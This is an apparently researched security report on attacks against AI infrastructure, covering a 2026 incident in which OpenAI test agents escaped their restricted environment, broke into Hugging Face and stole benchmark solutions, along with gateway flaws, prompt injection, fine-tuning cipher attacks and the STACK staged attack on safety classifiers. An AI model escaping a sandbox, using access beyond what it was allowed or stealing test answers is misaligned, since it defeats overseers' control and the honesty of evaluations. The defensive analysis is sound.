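Microsoft, Wiz, Check Point and Zenity sell products or services that protect AI systems, so they have a commercial interest in presenting the threat as serious. Their observations may still be accurate, and Microsoft's confidence levels help readers judge its claims. But Wiz gives no counts to show how common each pattern was. Elzer and colleagues, who work at a university, released their code and data so that others can check their figures.

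### The intrusion at Hugging Face

In July 2026, AI agents from OpenAI exploited a flaw in one program and moved into several parts of Hugging Face's internal systems. OpenAI was testing its models' ability to find and exploit software flaws. Hugging Face published its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) on 16 July, before it knew whose agents they were. OpenAI acknowledged its role on 21 July.

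*More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face* (Schneier, 2026) quotes the summary of a technical timeline that Hugging Face later published. The agents were working on a benchmark called ExploitGym. Hugging Face believes they inferred that the company might host the solutions and broke in to steal them instead of solving the tasks.

#### From OpenAI's test environment to Hugging Face

According to Elastic, a security company, the models included GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable unreleased model. For the test, OpenAI had made them less likely to refuse hacking tasks. The agents were supposed to stay inside a restricted environment, but they could download software packages through a proxy. They found a previously unknown flaw in the proxy and used it to reach the open internet. *Anatomy of a Frontier Lab Agent Intrusion* (Willison, 2026) identifies the proxy as JFrog's Artifactory.

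The agents then took over another organisation's code-testing environment and used it as their base. This environment had no direct connection to Hugging Face's internal network. The agents got in by using a public function to upload datasets that Hugging Face's servers would process automatically.

#### Two flaws in one dataset loader

A dataset on Hugging Face can include a configuration that specifies where the loader should find the data. The agents first tried to make the loader contact the cloud metadata service, as in an ordinary SSRF attack. An address allow-list blocked the attempt.

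They then used HDF5, a file format for large datasets that allows one file to refer to data stored in another. Their configuration pointed to files on the server. noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion* explains that the allow-list checked remote addresses but not local paths. The loader therefore returned the contents of local files, including the program's source code and its environment variables, which contained secrets and access tokens.

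The second flaw was in the same loader, which processed part of the configuration with Jinja2, a tool that fills in templates and can also evaluate code. Delinea's *Every credential was a read* reports that the agents put a template in a field meant for a number. When the loader filled in the template, it ran their code.

Fixing only one of these flaws could still have left the secrets exposed. The file flaw exposed them without running any code, and the template flaw let the agents run code that could have read them. Both attacks used the dataset interface, even though its allow-list blocked remote addresses as intended.

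#### Twelve hours of borrowed credentials

Hugging Face runs its services on Kubernetes, software that groups containers into *pods* and runs them across many machines. These machines are called *nodes*, and together they form a *cluster*. The dataset loader ran in one pod. Intelliway's *An AI agent breached Hugging Face* (2026), a secondary account of the timeline, lists what the agents did on 11 July.

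| Time (UTC) | What the agents used | What they gained |
|---|---|---|
| 10:10 | The pod's own access token | Information about the cluster |
| 15:51 | A token with write access | A dataset repository through which to pass data |
| 17:33 | Temporary cloud credentials | A list of cloud networks and clusters |
| 19:53 | New pods with full privileges | Administrator rights on 11 nodes |
| 19:59 | A fixed password from the loader's environment | Access to an internal database |
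| 20:23 | Access to stored secrets | 136 production keys from a single object |
| 21:23 | A stolen VPN key | A connection to the company's private network |
| 22:43 | An internal connector's shared credential | The equivalent of administrator rights across the environment |

The last step came about twelve and a half hours after the first. Most of these steps needed no new software flaw because the agents used valid credentials.

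Gaining administrator rights depended on two permissive settings. According to the podcast Dark Perimeter, a storage program had permission to create pods anywhere in the cluster, and no rule prevented a pod from running with full privileges or access to its host machine's files. The agents created such a pod, which gave them control of the machine.

Delinea notes that the database password had no expiry date. The agents logged in with it six minutes after gaining control of a node. They could read the database, but Hugging Face found no sign that they changed it or copied large parts of it.

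The agents accessed five datasets that seem to contain ExploitGym and CyberGym challenges and solutions. They also read some records of search queries. Hugging Face found no tampering with the models and datasets it offers to the public. The agents had gained far more access than they used, so the loss was small because of what they were looking for, not because the internal controls worked well.

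#### What Hugging Face changed

Hugging Face closed both flaws in the loader, rebuilt the compromised nodes and replaced the affected credentials. It also set stricter rules on what its clusters may run, which should make it harder for an intruder to start a pod with full privileges. These rules would still help if someone found another flaw in the loader, because code in an ordinary pod can do much less than code that controls the machine.

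Hugging Face also changed its alerts so that a serious warning now reaches a person within minutes on any day of the week. Much of the intrusion took place over a weekend, and TechTrenches' *The Guardrail Is Now Part of the Attack* says that the company's AI-based monitoring had connected the suspicious signals but failed to notify the team on duty.

Replacing credentials stops an intruder from using the stolen ones, but the next intruder can steal the new ones in the same way. SANS Internet Storm Center's *When the "Autonomous Attacker" Is Your Own AI Model* therefore recommends credentials that expire quickly and give each program only the rights it needs. Someone who stole a database password that was valid for an hour would have to use it within that hour or break in again.

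Hugging Face recovered about 17,600 of the agents' actions from 9 to 13 July, and Fortune (2026) reports that most of these actions failed. A human intruder could have found the same flaws, but might have given up after so many failures. Hugging Face, quoted by Willison, says that attacks at this speed make "ordinary weaknesses more expensive for defenders". A forgotten password or an overly broad permission is a greater risk when an attacker can try every route.

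### What attackers did with the access

OpenAI's agents were looking for test solutions, but most of the other attackers seem to have wanted money. Cryptocurrency miners appeared in two of Microsoft's three cases and in several of the attacks on Wiz's decoys. In Microsoft's cases, the attackers tuned the machines to mine on CPUs rather than GPUs. They could have done this on almost any server, but an AI gateway also held keys they could steal.

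An attacker with a provider key can run expensive models at the victim's expense, a practice called *LLMjacking*. Zenity Labs saw attackers try to run their own agents this way, including hacking agents, one aimed at a live website. An attacker could also sell the key or access to the model. None of these investigations traced a stolen key to a buyer, so they do not show how common such sales are.

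Cryptomining may also be over-represented because it is easier to notice than key theft. A miner keeps the processor busy and contacts a mining service, while a thief who copies a key may leave only one unusual connection. The victim might first learn of the theft from a provider's bill, or might never learn of it if the thief uses the key sparingly.

None of the recorded attacks used the cache-timing, fine-tuning or Rowhammer methods described earlier. Attackers had little reason to try them while default passwords and unpatched gateways were available. These sources would also probably have missed such attacks. Ollure has no model and no cache of other users' prompts, and if one customer of a large AI company slowly guessed another's prompt, only the provider's own logs would show it.

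## Controls at each interface and what each one misses

Many of the recorded intrusions began at an interface with a missing or faulty check, so better checks there would have helped. But even a perfect *per-interface control*, a defence that inspects or limits the traffic of only one interface, can miss a combined attack because its decisions depend only on that traffic, in which each step may look harmless.

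### Management interfaces: authentication and role checks

A role check compares the caller's role with the function the caller wants to use. Developers have to apply it to every management function, because an attacker needs only one unprotected function. LiteLLM lacked such a check on its configuration functions. ITPro's *LiteLLM flaws allow full admin control and API-key theft* reports that even users with read-only access could replace an administrator's credentials with their own. Check Point therefore advises operators to confirm in practice that limited accounts cannot exceed their permissions, according to Infosecurity Magazine.

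The Hacker News (2026) describes a separate chain of three LiteLLM flaws that Obsidian Security found. The attacker starts with a default low-privilege account, gains administrator rights and then runs code on the server. Obsidian scored the chain at 9.9. Version 1.83.14 was the first to include all the fixes, so operators who had upgraded only to 1.83.9 to close Check Point's flaws still lacked some of the fixes for this chain.

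vLLM leaves much of this checking to a proxy in front of the server. The proxy should admit only approved addresses, because a list of dangerous ones soon goes out of date. vLLM's current security guide lists the weight-update command among the calls that need no key, while an older edition of vLLM's guide did not. A proxy that blocked only the calls on the older list would let this command through. An allow-list has a weakness too, because it checks the address and not the code behind it. A plugin that the operator has enabled can register an existing vLLM address and silently replace its function.

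A role check that works correctly will still accept a stolen key, and it can also rely on an outdated permission decision. The Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), joint guidance from security agencies in five countries, describes a hypothetical customer-support agent whose permissions the system checks only at start-up. An attacker takes over a scheduling component and uses the agent's stored approval to reach sensitive account functions. Checking permissions on every call would prevent this.

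### Inference API: quotas and anomaly detection

Under a quota, the system counts something, such as requests per minute, and rejects work above a limit. vLLM limits how many separate replies one request can generate. The default limit is 16,384, but its developers suggest a value such as 64 or 128 for public services. They also recommend limiting request rates at the proxy.

Anomaly detection flags behaviour that differs from normal use, such as the long runs of nearly identical prompts in PromptPeek. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, David C, a technical director at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), also recommends watching for failed tool calls, since an attacker will probably have to refine an injection before it works.

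Both controls work only if the attack is large or unusual. The client that starved a vLLM server sent one valid request at a time, so a request limit would probably not have stopped it. A forged request to an internal port also counts as a single request, and the quota does not record where the server sent it.

### Fine-tuning: data screening and tests of the tuned model

Providers run a classifier over a customer's training examples and reject datasets with too much flagged content. Coded examples can get past this screening. *Towards Safeguarding LLM Fine-tuning APIs against Cipher Attacks* describes one code in which each example is a poem and the last words of its lines form the hidden message.

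Another attack, by Davies and colleagues, contains no harmful text even after decoding. It trains a model to refuse harmful multiple-choice questions, but to begin the refusal with "I refuse" when the answer is A and "I'm sorry" when the answer is B. The probe that worked well on coded prompts was not trained on this attack, and its developers left testing it on the attack for later work.

Testing the tuned model with requests in the form the attacker uses is a stronger control because it checks the result of the training. It can also reveal accidental damage. Qi and colleagues found that fine-tuning on as few as 10 harmless examples could lead a model to comply with harmful requests 80.8 per cent of the time.

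Neither control restricts the training losses that a Fun-tuning attacker needs. Restricting those losses, or the probabilities that the inference API returns, requires a separate control.

### Uploads: safe formats and isolated loading

A safe model format, such as safetensors, stores numbers and descriptions but no executable code. An operator can refuse all other formats and load each file in an isolated process with no network access, keys or customer data.

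Isolation is necessary because a file without code can still exploit a fault in the loader. The file in the Ollama chain, for example, contained a false size but no code. A similar attack uses embeddings, the lists of numbers that represent text or media. A client can send a few hundred bytes that declare a shape requiring hundreds of gigabytes, so vLLM checks the declared size before allocating memory. If a loader lacks such a check, isolation still prevents it from leaking other customers' prompts.

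These measures do not check how the model behaves. An adapter in a safe format can still change the model's answers, so vLLM's developers advise letting only trusted administrators load adapters at run time.

### Tool connectors: scoped permissions and user approval

A scoped permission limits a connector to particular data and actions. The US National Security Agency's *Model Context Protocol (MCP)* (2026) describes a GitHub connector that received access to all of a user's repositories. A malicious tool could use that access to copy private material into a public repository. Separate permissions for each repository would limit such a leak.

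User approval of a connector may cover only the version the user saw. In one demonstration, researchers connected an assistant to a trusted WhatsApp connector and a malicious connector. The malicious connector had a harmless tool description at installation, but replaced it with hidden instructions after its second use. Those instructions made the assistant expose the user's messages. An approval tied to the exact description would have lapsed when the text changed. A scope check on the WhatsApp connector would still have passed, because that connector needed to read messages.

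The system also has to check the permissions of the person making a request, as well as those of the agent carrying it out. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners describe a hypothetical agent that installs updates and has broad rights to change files. An employee outside the privileged IT group asks it to install a patch and "clean up the firewall logs", and it does both because its own rights allow it. A check on the employee's rights would refuse the second task.

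David C cites a similar rule for outside text, which says that when a model processes information from someone, its privileges should drop to that person's level. Under this rule, an assistant that reads a stranger's email would lose access to the company's files. Information-flow control, as in CaMeL, applies restrictions to individual values instead of the whole session.

### Internal ports: authenticated and encrypted links

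With *mutual TLS*, two programs encrypt their connection and each checks the other's certificate. An attacker who reaches an internal port then also needs a certificate that the receiving program accepts.

vLLM does not encrypt traffic between its machines, so an operator has to add this protection, for example with a *sidecar*, a helper program that handles another program's connections. This can create a new problem. If the sidecar attaches the API server's certificate to everything the server sends, it will do the same for a forged request. The receiving program therefore also has to limit which functions the API server may call. Encryption doesn't help if the attacker already controls one of the two programs.

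### Where the controls leave gaps

The table below shows which of the six groups of controls apply to each of the four ways interfaces combine. A filled cell means that the group can hinder some attacks of that kind.

| Control | One interface gives access to another | Leaked information helps elsewhere | Interfaces share state | An action stays below each threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Authentication and role checks | Refuses callers without the right role | Makes a leaked internal name less useful | | |
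| Quotas and anomaly detection | | Slows attacks that need many guesses | Limits floods from one customer | |
| Data screening and tests of tuned models | | | Tests changed weights before use | |
| Safe formats and isolated loading | Stops uploaded code from using the server's rights | Keeps secrets away from the loader | | |
| Scoped permissions and user approval | Limits what an injected instruction can reach | Limits what a connector can read | | |
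| Authenticated, encrypted links | Refuses internal callers without a certificate | Hides traffic from eavesdroppers | | |

The last column is empty because each control measures only its own interface's share of the activity.

Most of the shared-state column is empty because the attacker and the victim may both act within their permissions. In the earlier poisoned document index example, role checks would correctly permit both the upload and the employee's question. Tests of tuned models are an exception because they examine the shared object itself, the model's weights. For other shared objects, the operator has to inspect the contents or separate the objects by customer, as with isolated caches.

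The two fine-tuning cells are empty for a different reason. Screening checks whether the examples would teach harmful behaviour, but not whether they would help the customer attack another system. A provider could also screen for injections, but this might reject data from developers who are training a model to resist them.

### One identity and joined logs

To detect an action split across interfaces, an operator needs to know that the same customer is behind each part. The operator therefore needs to use one customer identity across the inference API, fine-tuning endpoint, connectors and management functions. The customer can still have separate keys with different rights if the operator links them to that identity.

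The joint guidance recommends giving each agent its own cryptographic keys, keeping a registry of approved agents, and refusing any agent or key not listed there. The log should also record the person who made the original request. Otherwise, an attacker who misuses a trusted agent leaves records that look like the agent's normal work.

#### An attack split between two accounts

In this illustrative example, a provider raises an alarm when an account starts more than 50 fine-tuning jobs or sends more than 20 injection-like prompts in a day. A customer prepares a Fun-tuning attack over three days, using one account for each service.

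| | Fine-tuning log | Inference log | Joined log |
|---|---|---|---|
| Activity each day | 30 small jobs | 15 suspicious prompts to the base model | The suspicious prompts repeat text from the jobs |
| Likely innocent explanation | A developer is comparing settings | A developer is testing an assistant's defences | Less clear, because the customer never uses a tuned model |
| Alarm | No | No | Yes |

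An honest developer usually tunes a model and then tests it. This customer never uses the tuned models and instead sends the training text to the original model, which suggests that the customer ran the tuning jobs to obtain loss values. These facts appear together only in the joined log. A security team testing its own product could behave the same way, so a person should review the case before the provider closes the accounts.

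The method fails if the attacker registers the accounts under two unrelated identities. It also fails if an AI gateway sends every customer's requests under one key without identifying who made them. A provider could look for matching text across all customers, but that would mean comparing private data from unrelated customers.

#### What joined logs cost in privacy

Joining logs lets the provider learn much more about each customer. In the example, the provider has to keep training data and prompts for at least three days in a form it can compare. The prompts may include medical questions, trade secrets or passwords that a user pasted by mistake, and a thief who gains access to the log gets all of this in one place.

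Official advice encourages detailed logging. David C suggests logging enough to identify suspicious activity, potentially including a model's full input and output. The NSA recommends recording the exact parameters of each tool call and the identities involved, and sending these logs to the organisation's central monitoring system.

The provider can reduce the exposure by storing *hashes*, short codes calculated from each text, instead of the text itself. Identical texts produce identical hashes, so the provider can still find exact repetitions. But changing one character produces a different hash, so an attacker can easily avoid a match. Someone who steals the log can also test guesses at short texts by hashing them and comparing the results. The provider could hash short overlapping pieces of each text to catch edited copies, but short pieces are easier to guess.

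The joint guidance advises operators to prevent agents from writing to logs. This restriction would also have stopped the imaginary update agent from deleting the firewall's records. The provider should limit who can read the logs and should delete the logged text after a fixed period.

### Egress control

To set up egress control, the operator lists the destinations each process needs and blocks all others. For example, an AI gateway has to contact model providers, while a GPU worker may need no connection outside its cluster.

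An allowlist of outbound destinations can stop the last step of an attack regardless of how the attacker got in. With such a list, callers who used the LiteLLM flaw to redirect requests could not have sent provider keys to an unlisted server. The NSA recommends a filtering proxy that permits only particular addresses and access methods for outside connections.

The main weakness is that a permitted destination can pass data on, as Teams did in EchoLeak and DNS did in Amazon's code sandbox. vLLM's list of approved media sites has a similar problem, because an approved site can redirect the server to an internal address. Operators who rely on the list should use the vLLM setting that stops the server from following redirects.

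### Short-lived credentials and separate processes

An attacker who keeps control of the process that renews a short-lived credential can keep getting new ones. The operator should therefore also limit what each credential permits, so that a key for reading one dataset does not also give access to a database.

Connectors often lack these limits. According to the NSA, the MCP specification does not require implementations to expire tokens or replace them regularly. The agency recommends adding signatures and expiry times to sensitive messages, which would stop an attacker from resending a valid message recorded earlier.

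Separate processes keep untrusted input away from credentials. Hugging Face's dataset loader held a database password, and LiteLLM's connection test started programs with the rights of a gateway that held provider keys. If these functions had run in processes without these credentials, an attacker could still have run code but would have found much less to steal.

vLLM lets operators specify credentials that it should not copy to Ray workers. But its developers say that withholding them is not a meaningful security boundary on its own, because anyone with access to the cluster can still run code on every machine. An operator who wants to give two groups of workers different rights needs two clusters.

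### Official guidance and the assumptions of maintainers

On 1 May, the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA, 2026) announced the joint guidance it had produced with agencies including the NSA and the NCSC. The guidance warns of multi-step attacks in which one compromised component affects the rest of a system, and several of its examples cross interfaces. Its conclusion, quoted by ASIS International, warns that "combined risks" become harder to predict, observe and contain as agents gain authority.

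In its separate advice on MCP, the NSA goes further and rejects the view that the protocol's risks are "isolated problems that can be patched at the interface or endpoint level". David C discusses a narrower combination, in which a model reads untrusted text and can call tools. He advises designers to assume that an attacker who controls the text can use those tools directly.

The joint guidance draws on the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) mainly for *zero trust*, and refers operators to NIST's guidance on it. Under zero trust, a request gains no rights merely by coming from inside the network. NIST wrote its guidance for computer networks in general, so operators have to work out how it applies to engine workers and caches.

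Inference engines often rely on operators to secure them. vLLM's developers expect operators to place internal traffic on a private network. Its optional gRPC interface, a separate port for inference and control commands, has no authentication or encryption. OpenVINO's *Security Considerations*, the guide to another model server, recommends a proxy for encryption and user authorisation. According to TechInformed, the MCP specification likewise leaves consent, privacy and tool safety to the developers who implement it.

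These documents tell operators which protections to add. vLLM's developers also describe one combined attack, in which an injected prompt leads a code tool to attack internal ports. But an operator can follow the instructions and still be exposed. *PYSEC-2026-567*, an entry in the OSV database of open-source vulnerabilities, describes a vLLM service that transfers cached data between machines. Operators could specify a private address for the service, but PyTorch still made a port listen on every network interface. An attacker who reached that port could take control of the server.

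OSV's *PYSEC-2026-2016* (2026) describes another internal vLLM connection that listened on every interface and could expose data. OSV's *PYSEC-2026-2017* reports that the maintainers left a flaw in the older V0 engine unfixed because they considered the fix too invasive for an engine that was already off by default. They told users to keep the engine on a secure network instead. A connector inside that network can undo this protection, so operators should test from each connector which internal ports it can reach.

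### Familiar failures or new problems?

Security specialists disagree about how much of this is new. Christopher Jess of Black Duck, an application-security company, called the two LiteLLM flaws that Check Point disclosed "familiar application security failures" in Infosecurity Magazine. Check Point, quoted by ITPro, said both belong to "well understood classes of security error". ITPro cites missing authorisation checks, insecure password storage and other faults with established remedies.

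The chains in Triton and Ollama support this view, since they depended on missing ownership and size checks. The recorded intrusions also support it, since attackers mostly used exposed services and stolen credentials. The joint guidance calls AI systems "fundamentally IT systems" and recommends managing their security within existing frameworks.

David C argues that prompt injection differs fundamentally from older flaws such as SQL injection, in which an attacker enters text that a database treats as part of a command. Developers can prevent SQL injection with a parameterised query, which keeps the command separate from the user's text. A language model has no such separation because it processes all its input as one sequence. David C therefore expects that developers may never fully eliminate prompt injection, and advises against using a model where the remaining risk is unacceptable.

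In its advice on MCP, the NSA also says that agents introduce risks that established defences do not adequately address. The agency co-wrote the joint guidance, which has a different emphasis. An organisation can follow both by managing AI security within its existing framework and adding controls for models that follow instructions.

The case for new controls is weaker for shared serving state, because timing leaks and competition for resources are old problems on shared computers, and separating customers is a conventional remedy. Another familiar fault is in vLLM's media cache, which lets clients label images with identifiers. If two customers use the same identifier for different images, vLLM may use the first customer's image to answer the second customer's request. Unpredictable identifiers prevent this. However, inference engines make such problems harder to find, because they process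 many customers' requests in one batch.

Critics of the familiar view have the better argument about instruction-following, because no known fix removes the flaw. Yet most of the controls they recommend are familiar, including narrow permissions, checks outside the model and monitoring. An operator with an exposed gateway should fix the gateway's role checks before buying an injection filter. Any assistant that reads strangers' messages needs restricted tools, even if every role check works.

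## What several layers of defence add

An operator who fixes the gateway's role checks and also restricts the assistant's tools has two layers of defence. How much the second layer adds depends on whether an attacker has to pass both and whether a method that defeats one also defeats the other. The numbers in the first three parts below are illustrative.

### When pass rates multiply and when risks accumulate

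Suppose an attacker has to pass three layers to reach a goal, and each layer lets 10 per cent of attempts through. If the layers fail independently, the chance of passing all three is 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1, or 0.1 per cent. Each further layer of the same quality divides the chance by ten.

Unlike extra layers of defence, extra interfaces make an attack more likely to succeed. If an attacker can reach the goal through any one of eight interfaces, and each has an independent 5 per cent chance of letting the attacker in, the chance that at least one does is 1 − 0.95⁸, or about 34 per cent. An attack graph joins layers with "and", because the attacker must get through all of them, and interfaces with "or", because any one is enough.

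Real systems combine multiple interfaces with layers of defence. Suppose eight interfaces lead to the same stored keys. Seven have three layers each, but the eighth, a forgotten management port, has only one. Each layer lets through 10 per cent of attempts, and the attacker tries each interface once.

| Change to the defences | Chance that the attacker gets the keys |
|---|---|
| None | 10.6% |
| A fourth layer on each of the seven well-protected interfaces | 10.1% |
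| A second layer on the management port | 1.7% |
| One layer in front of the keys, on every route | 1.1% |

Adding seven layers in the wrong places barely reduces the risk, because nearly all of it comes from the management port. A layer in front of the keys reduces the risk most, and the operator can add it without knowing which interface is weak. Every route to the keys passes through that layer, so adding it is like fixing the one flaw that all routes in an attack graph share.

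### Failures with a common cause

Multiplying the layers' pass rates gives the correct combined rate only if the layers fail independently. In a *common-cause failure*, one fault or technique defeats several defences at once. For example, two filters may both misclassify the same unusual wording.

Let p be the share of attempts that each layer lets through, c the share that passes every layer for a common reason, and n the number of layers. If the remaining attempts pass or fail independently at each layer, then:

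chance of passing all layers = c + (1 − c) × ((p − c) / (1 − c))ⁿ

If p is 10 per cent and c is 5 per cent, the common cause accounts for almost all successful attacks once there are three layers.

| Number of layers | Independent failures | Common cause in 5% of attempts |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 10% |
| 2 | 1% | 5.3% |
| 3 | 0.1% | 5.0% |
| 4 | 0.01% | 5.0% |

Three layers of defence that share a common cause of failure let through about fifty times as many attacks as three independent layers. Adding a fourth layer makes no visible difference.

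An operator who tests each layer alone cannot tell the two cases apart, because each layer lets through 10 per cent of attacks in both. The operator should instead measure what share of the test attacks that passed the first layer also pass the second. This share is still 10 per cent if the layers are independent, but about 53 per cent with the common cause.

Dependence between layers can also help the defender. If developers design a second layer to catch what the first one misses, the two together may let through a smaller share of attacks than the product of their separate miss rates.

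### What an attacker learns from a refusal

Attackers learn from failed attempts, which the calculations so far ignore. If each layer independently lets through 10 per cent of attempts, an attacker who has to pass three layers at once needs 1,000 tries on average. An attacker who can work on one layer at a time needs about 10 tries for each, or 30 in total. A thief has the same advantage with a three-dial lock if each dial clicks at the right digit.

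This shortcut works only if the attacker can tell which layer refused an attempt, and if a solution for one layer keeps working while the attacker changes the rest of the request. When both conditions hold, each new layer adds 10 tries instead of multiplying the number of tries by 10.

A provider can limit the number of tries by closing an account after a fixed number of refused attempts. Such limits work much better when refusals reveal little to the attacker.

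| Limit on tries | Chance of success without feedback | Chance of success one layer at a time |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 2% | 32% |
| 100 | 9.5% | 99.8% |

Feedback can defeat layers that have no fault in common. In EchoLeak, Aim Labs found a different way past each of Copilot's controls.

### STACK, an attack on one safeguard at a time

Some providers use one text classifier to check the user's request before it reaches the model and another to check the reply before it reaches the user. *STACK* (McKenzie, Hollinsworth et al., 2025) tested whether an attacker could defeat such a pipeline one part at a time. The attack uses only the inference API, so it does not combine interfaces, but the same reasoning applies to controls at different interfaces.

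McKenzie and colleagues built their pipelines around Qwen3-14B, an open model, and compared six classifiers. Four were models trained to recognise harmful text, and two were general-purpose models that the researchers prompted with examples. They set every pipeline to refuse 15 per cent of harmless requests. That is more false alarms than most applications could tolerate, so the test favoured the defender.

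The harmful requests came from two datasets. StrongREJECT has 313 requests on subjects such as illegal goods, violence and disinformation, some of which could have an innocent purpose. ClearHarm's requests are about weapons and have no innocent purpose. GPT-4o judged the replies, and an attack counted as a success only if the reply got full marks for being specific and convincing.

Three published attacks broke all the pipelines that used purpose-trained classifiers. The best pipeline used a general model, Gemma 2, for both classifiers, and none of the three attacks succeeded against it on ClearHarm. McKenzie and colleagues then tried their staged attack, which finds a way past each part in turn and combines the results in one request.

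| Attack on the best pipeline | What the attacker learned from the target beforehand | Success on ClearHarm | Computing cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Published attacks | Nothing | 0% | Not given |
| Staged attack | Which part blocked each request | 71% | About $1,000 |
| Staged attack prepared on a different pipeline | Which prepared texts worked on each classifier | 33% | About $30 |

The costs exclude the many trial runs that McKenzie and colleagues needed to find good settings.

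#### What the results depended on

The rise from 0 to 71 per cent reflects more than the value of feedback, because the published attacks did not adapt to the classifiers, while the staged attack searched for text that would mislead them. A fairer comparison would use an equally adaptive attacker who was not told which part had refused. The 71 per cent also comes from the best of four versions, and each request counted as a success if any of 40 rewordings worked.

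The layers still gave some protection. Text that got the attack past the classifiers sometimes also made the model's answer less useful. As a result, the staged attack succeeded less often against the full pipeline than a simpler attack did against the unprotected model.

The staged attack would also be easy to notice on a commercial service. The published settings imply roughly 260,000 queries per run against the input classifier, and McKenzie and colleagues made 20 such runs on their own machines. A provider that closes accounts after repeated refusals would have many chances to stop the attack.

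The version of the attack prepared on other systems avoids that problem, because it sends the target only 40 queries for each harmful request. McKenzie and colleagues present it as initial evidence that an attacker doesn't need access to the target to design the attack. But to save time, they chose the best texts by testing them on the target's individual classifiers, which a real attacker may be unable to do. They argue that an attacker could instead test combinations on the whole pipeline, though they did not try this.

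This version would also fail if the output classifier read the reply while the model was still writing it, because the classifier would reach the harmful content before the text meant to mislead it. But the user may then receive the beginning of a harmful answer before the classifier stops it, and could piece together several such fragments.

#### Commercial models and advice to their developers

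McKenzie and colleagues also found weaknesses in the safeguards of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 and OpenAI's GPT-5 by attacking one component at a time. The Opus 4 API disclosed which component had blocked a request. GPT-5 did not, but an attacker could infer this from side channels over several queries. Both models date from 2025, so these findings do not show how well current models' safeguards work.

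Anthropic had earlier tested a similar pipeline by asking people to break it. McKenzie and colleagues warn that a time-limited test could make a system look much more secure than it is, because a determined attacker can spend longer and automate the search for attacks.

The main advice is to make every refusal look the same, whichever part of the system caused it. For example, when a classifier blocks a request, the provider can have the model write the refusal. The provider should also run each request through every stage, even after one has rejected it, so that the time to a refusal doesn't reveal which stage rejected it. Running every stage uses more computing power, and uniform refusals make it harder for honest developers to find out why the service blocked a request.

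Uniform refusals would not stop an attacker who practises on a similar classifier elsewhere. McKenzie and colleagues therefore advise providers not to release their classifiers, or closely related ones, as open models or separate moderation services. They also recommend training classifiers on private data or building them from an unpublished model, so that the classifier an attacker practises on differs more from the real one.

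A *transcript classifier* reads the request and the reply together, which helps it judge an ambiguous reply. McKenzie and colleagues avoided this design because text in the request that misleads the input classifier could also mislead the transcript classifier. Their output classifier reads only the reply, so an attacker can influence it only through what the model writes.

### The same flaw in several inference engines

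Software can also have common-cause failures. An operator might run the main model on vLLM and a guardrail model on SGLang so that a flaw in one engine does not expose both models, but this does not protect against a flaw in code that both engines share.

*ShadowMQ* (Lumelsky, 2025) describes a flaw in Meta's Llama Stack, which Lumelsky's team at the security company Oligo was studying in 2024. The software received messages through ZeroMQ, a library for communication between processes, and decoded them with *pickle*, a Python format that can run code when a program loads it. The connection did not check who had sent a message, so anyone who could reach the port could run code on the server.

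Oligo then found nearly identical code in other engines. Developers had copied whole files between projects with few changes, and the vulnerable file in SGLang began with a note that it was adapted from vLLM. Modular's Max Server reused code from both. Oligo named the pattern ShadowMQ.

| Software | Response that Lumelsky reports |
|---|---|
| Meta's Llama Stack | Replaced pickle with JSON, a format for plain data, in October 2024 |
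| vLLM | Made a newer engine without the flaw the default in May 2025 |
| NVIDIA's TensorRT-LLM | Added a check that the sender holds a secret key in May 2025 |
| Modular's Max Server | Replaced pickle with msgpack, another data format, in June 2025 |
| SGLang | Incomplete fixes by November 2025 |
| Microsoft's Sarathi-Serve, a research system | No fix by November 2025 |

NVIDIA's check blocks messages from senders who don't have the key, but an attacker who takes over a process that holds the key can still send messages the server will accept. A plain data format keeps executable instructions out of messages, whoever sends them. vLLM's change protects only operators who use the newer engine.

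A flaw in vLLM was most useful to an attacker who had already broken in. The other machines in a vLLM deployment connect to a primary machine and decode the data it sends. According to OSV, an attacker who controlled the primary machine could use the flaw to take over the rest. An operator who counted each machine as a separate layer of defence would have overestimated the protection.

Assessors again scored severity differently, and The Hacker News (2025) lists scores of both 6.3 and 9.3 for the Llama Stack flaw. Oligo also found thousands of ZeroMQ ports exposed to the internet, some of which clearly belonged to working inference servers. Lumelsky does not say how many of these had the flaw, and Oligo sells a product that detects it.

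#### New cases in 2026

Unsafe deserialisation continued to turn up in inference engines after ShadowMQ was publicised. Orca Security found three more cases in SGLang, two of which let an outsider run code if the operator had exposed certain features to the network. INCIBE's *CVE-2026-14890* (2026) describes another in SGLang's system for backing up parts of a model. OSV's *CVE-2026-26210* (2026) reports that KTransformers, another inference engine, accepted pickle messages through an unauthenticated ZeroMQ port open on every network interface.

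Some variants would escape a simple search for the original pattern. LightLLM received its pickle data over WebSocket, a different kind of connection, according to NVD's *CVE-2026-26220*. VulnCheck's *LMDeploy Remote Code Execution via Unsafe Pickle Deserialization* explains that LMDeploy checked each message's type only after pickle had loaded the message and run any code inside it.

LMCache, which stores and shares KV caches for inference engines, had a similar flaw. According to *Lmcache*, an October 2026 entry on the vulnerability tracker vuln.today, LMCache received messages in msgpack, the format Modular had adopted as a remedy. Msgpack lets developers add their own data types, and LMCache passed data of one such type to pickle. A reviewer who saw only that the port used msgpack could have concluded that it was safe.

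By default, LMCache accepts these messages only from its own machine. An operator who runs it across several machines has to open the port to the network, and an attacker who can reach that port can then run code without an account. The official container images run LMCache as root, so the attacker's code runs as root in those containers. vuln.today lists a severity score of 9.8 and a patch.

LMCache's developers may have copied the flaw or introduced it separately, since pickle is convenient and developers under the same pressure for speed may make the same choice. Either way, two products with the same mistake do not give an operator independent layers of defence.

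#### Several controls behind one open port

vuln.today describes other LMCache flaws from the same day that show a different kind of dependence. In one of LMCache's modes, its management service listened on every network interface and required no login. Anyone who could reach it could read credentials from the server's environment, delete cached data and change customers' storage quotas. By lowering one customer's quota, an attacker could make LMCache discard that customer's cached data.

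LMCache's monitoring service could forward requests only to addresses on a list. Such a list should prevent SSRF, but callers could add entries without logging in. An attacker could therefore add an internal address, ask the service to contact it, and read the reply.

The quota, the address list and the stored credentials all depended on outsiders being unable to reach LMCache's ports, although a diagram of this system might show them as separate items, each with its own protection.

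### Malicious releases of LiteLLM

An attacker who can change the software before the operator installs it may not need to defeat any interface. A group called TeamPCP attacked LiteLLM this way in March 2026, according to Help Net Security. The attack led to malicious LiteLLM versions being published on the Python Package Index (PyPI), from which developers install Python software.

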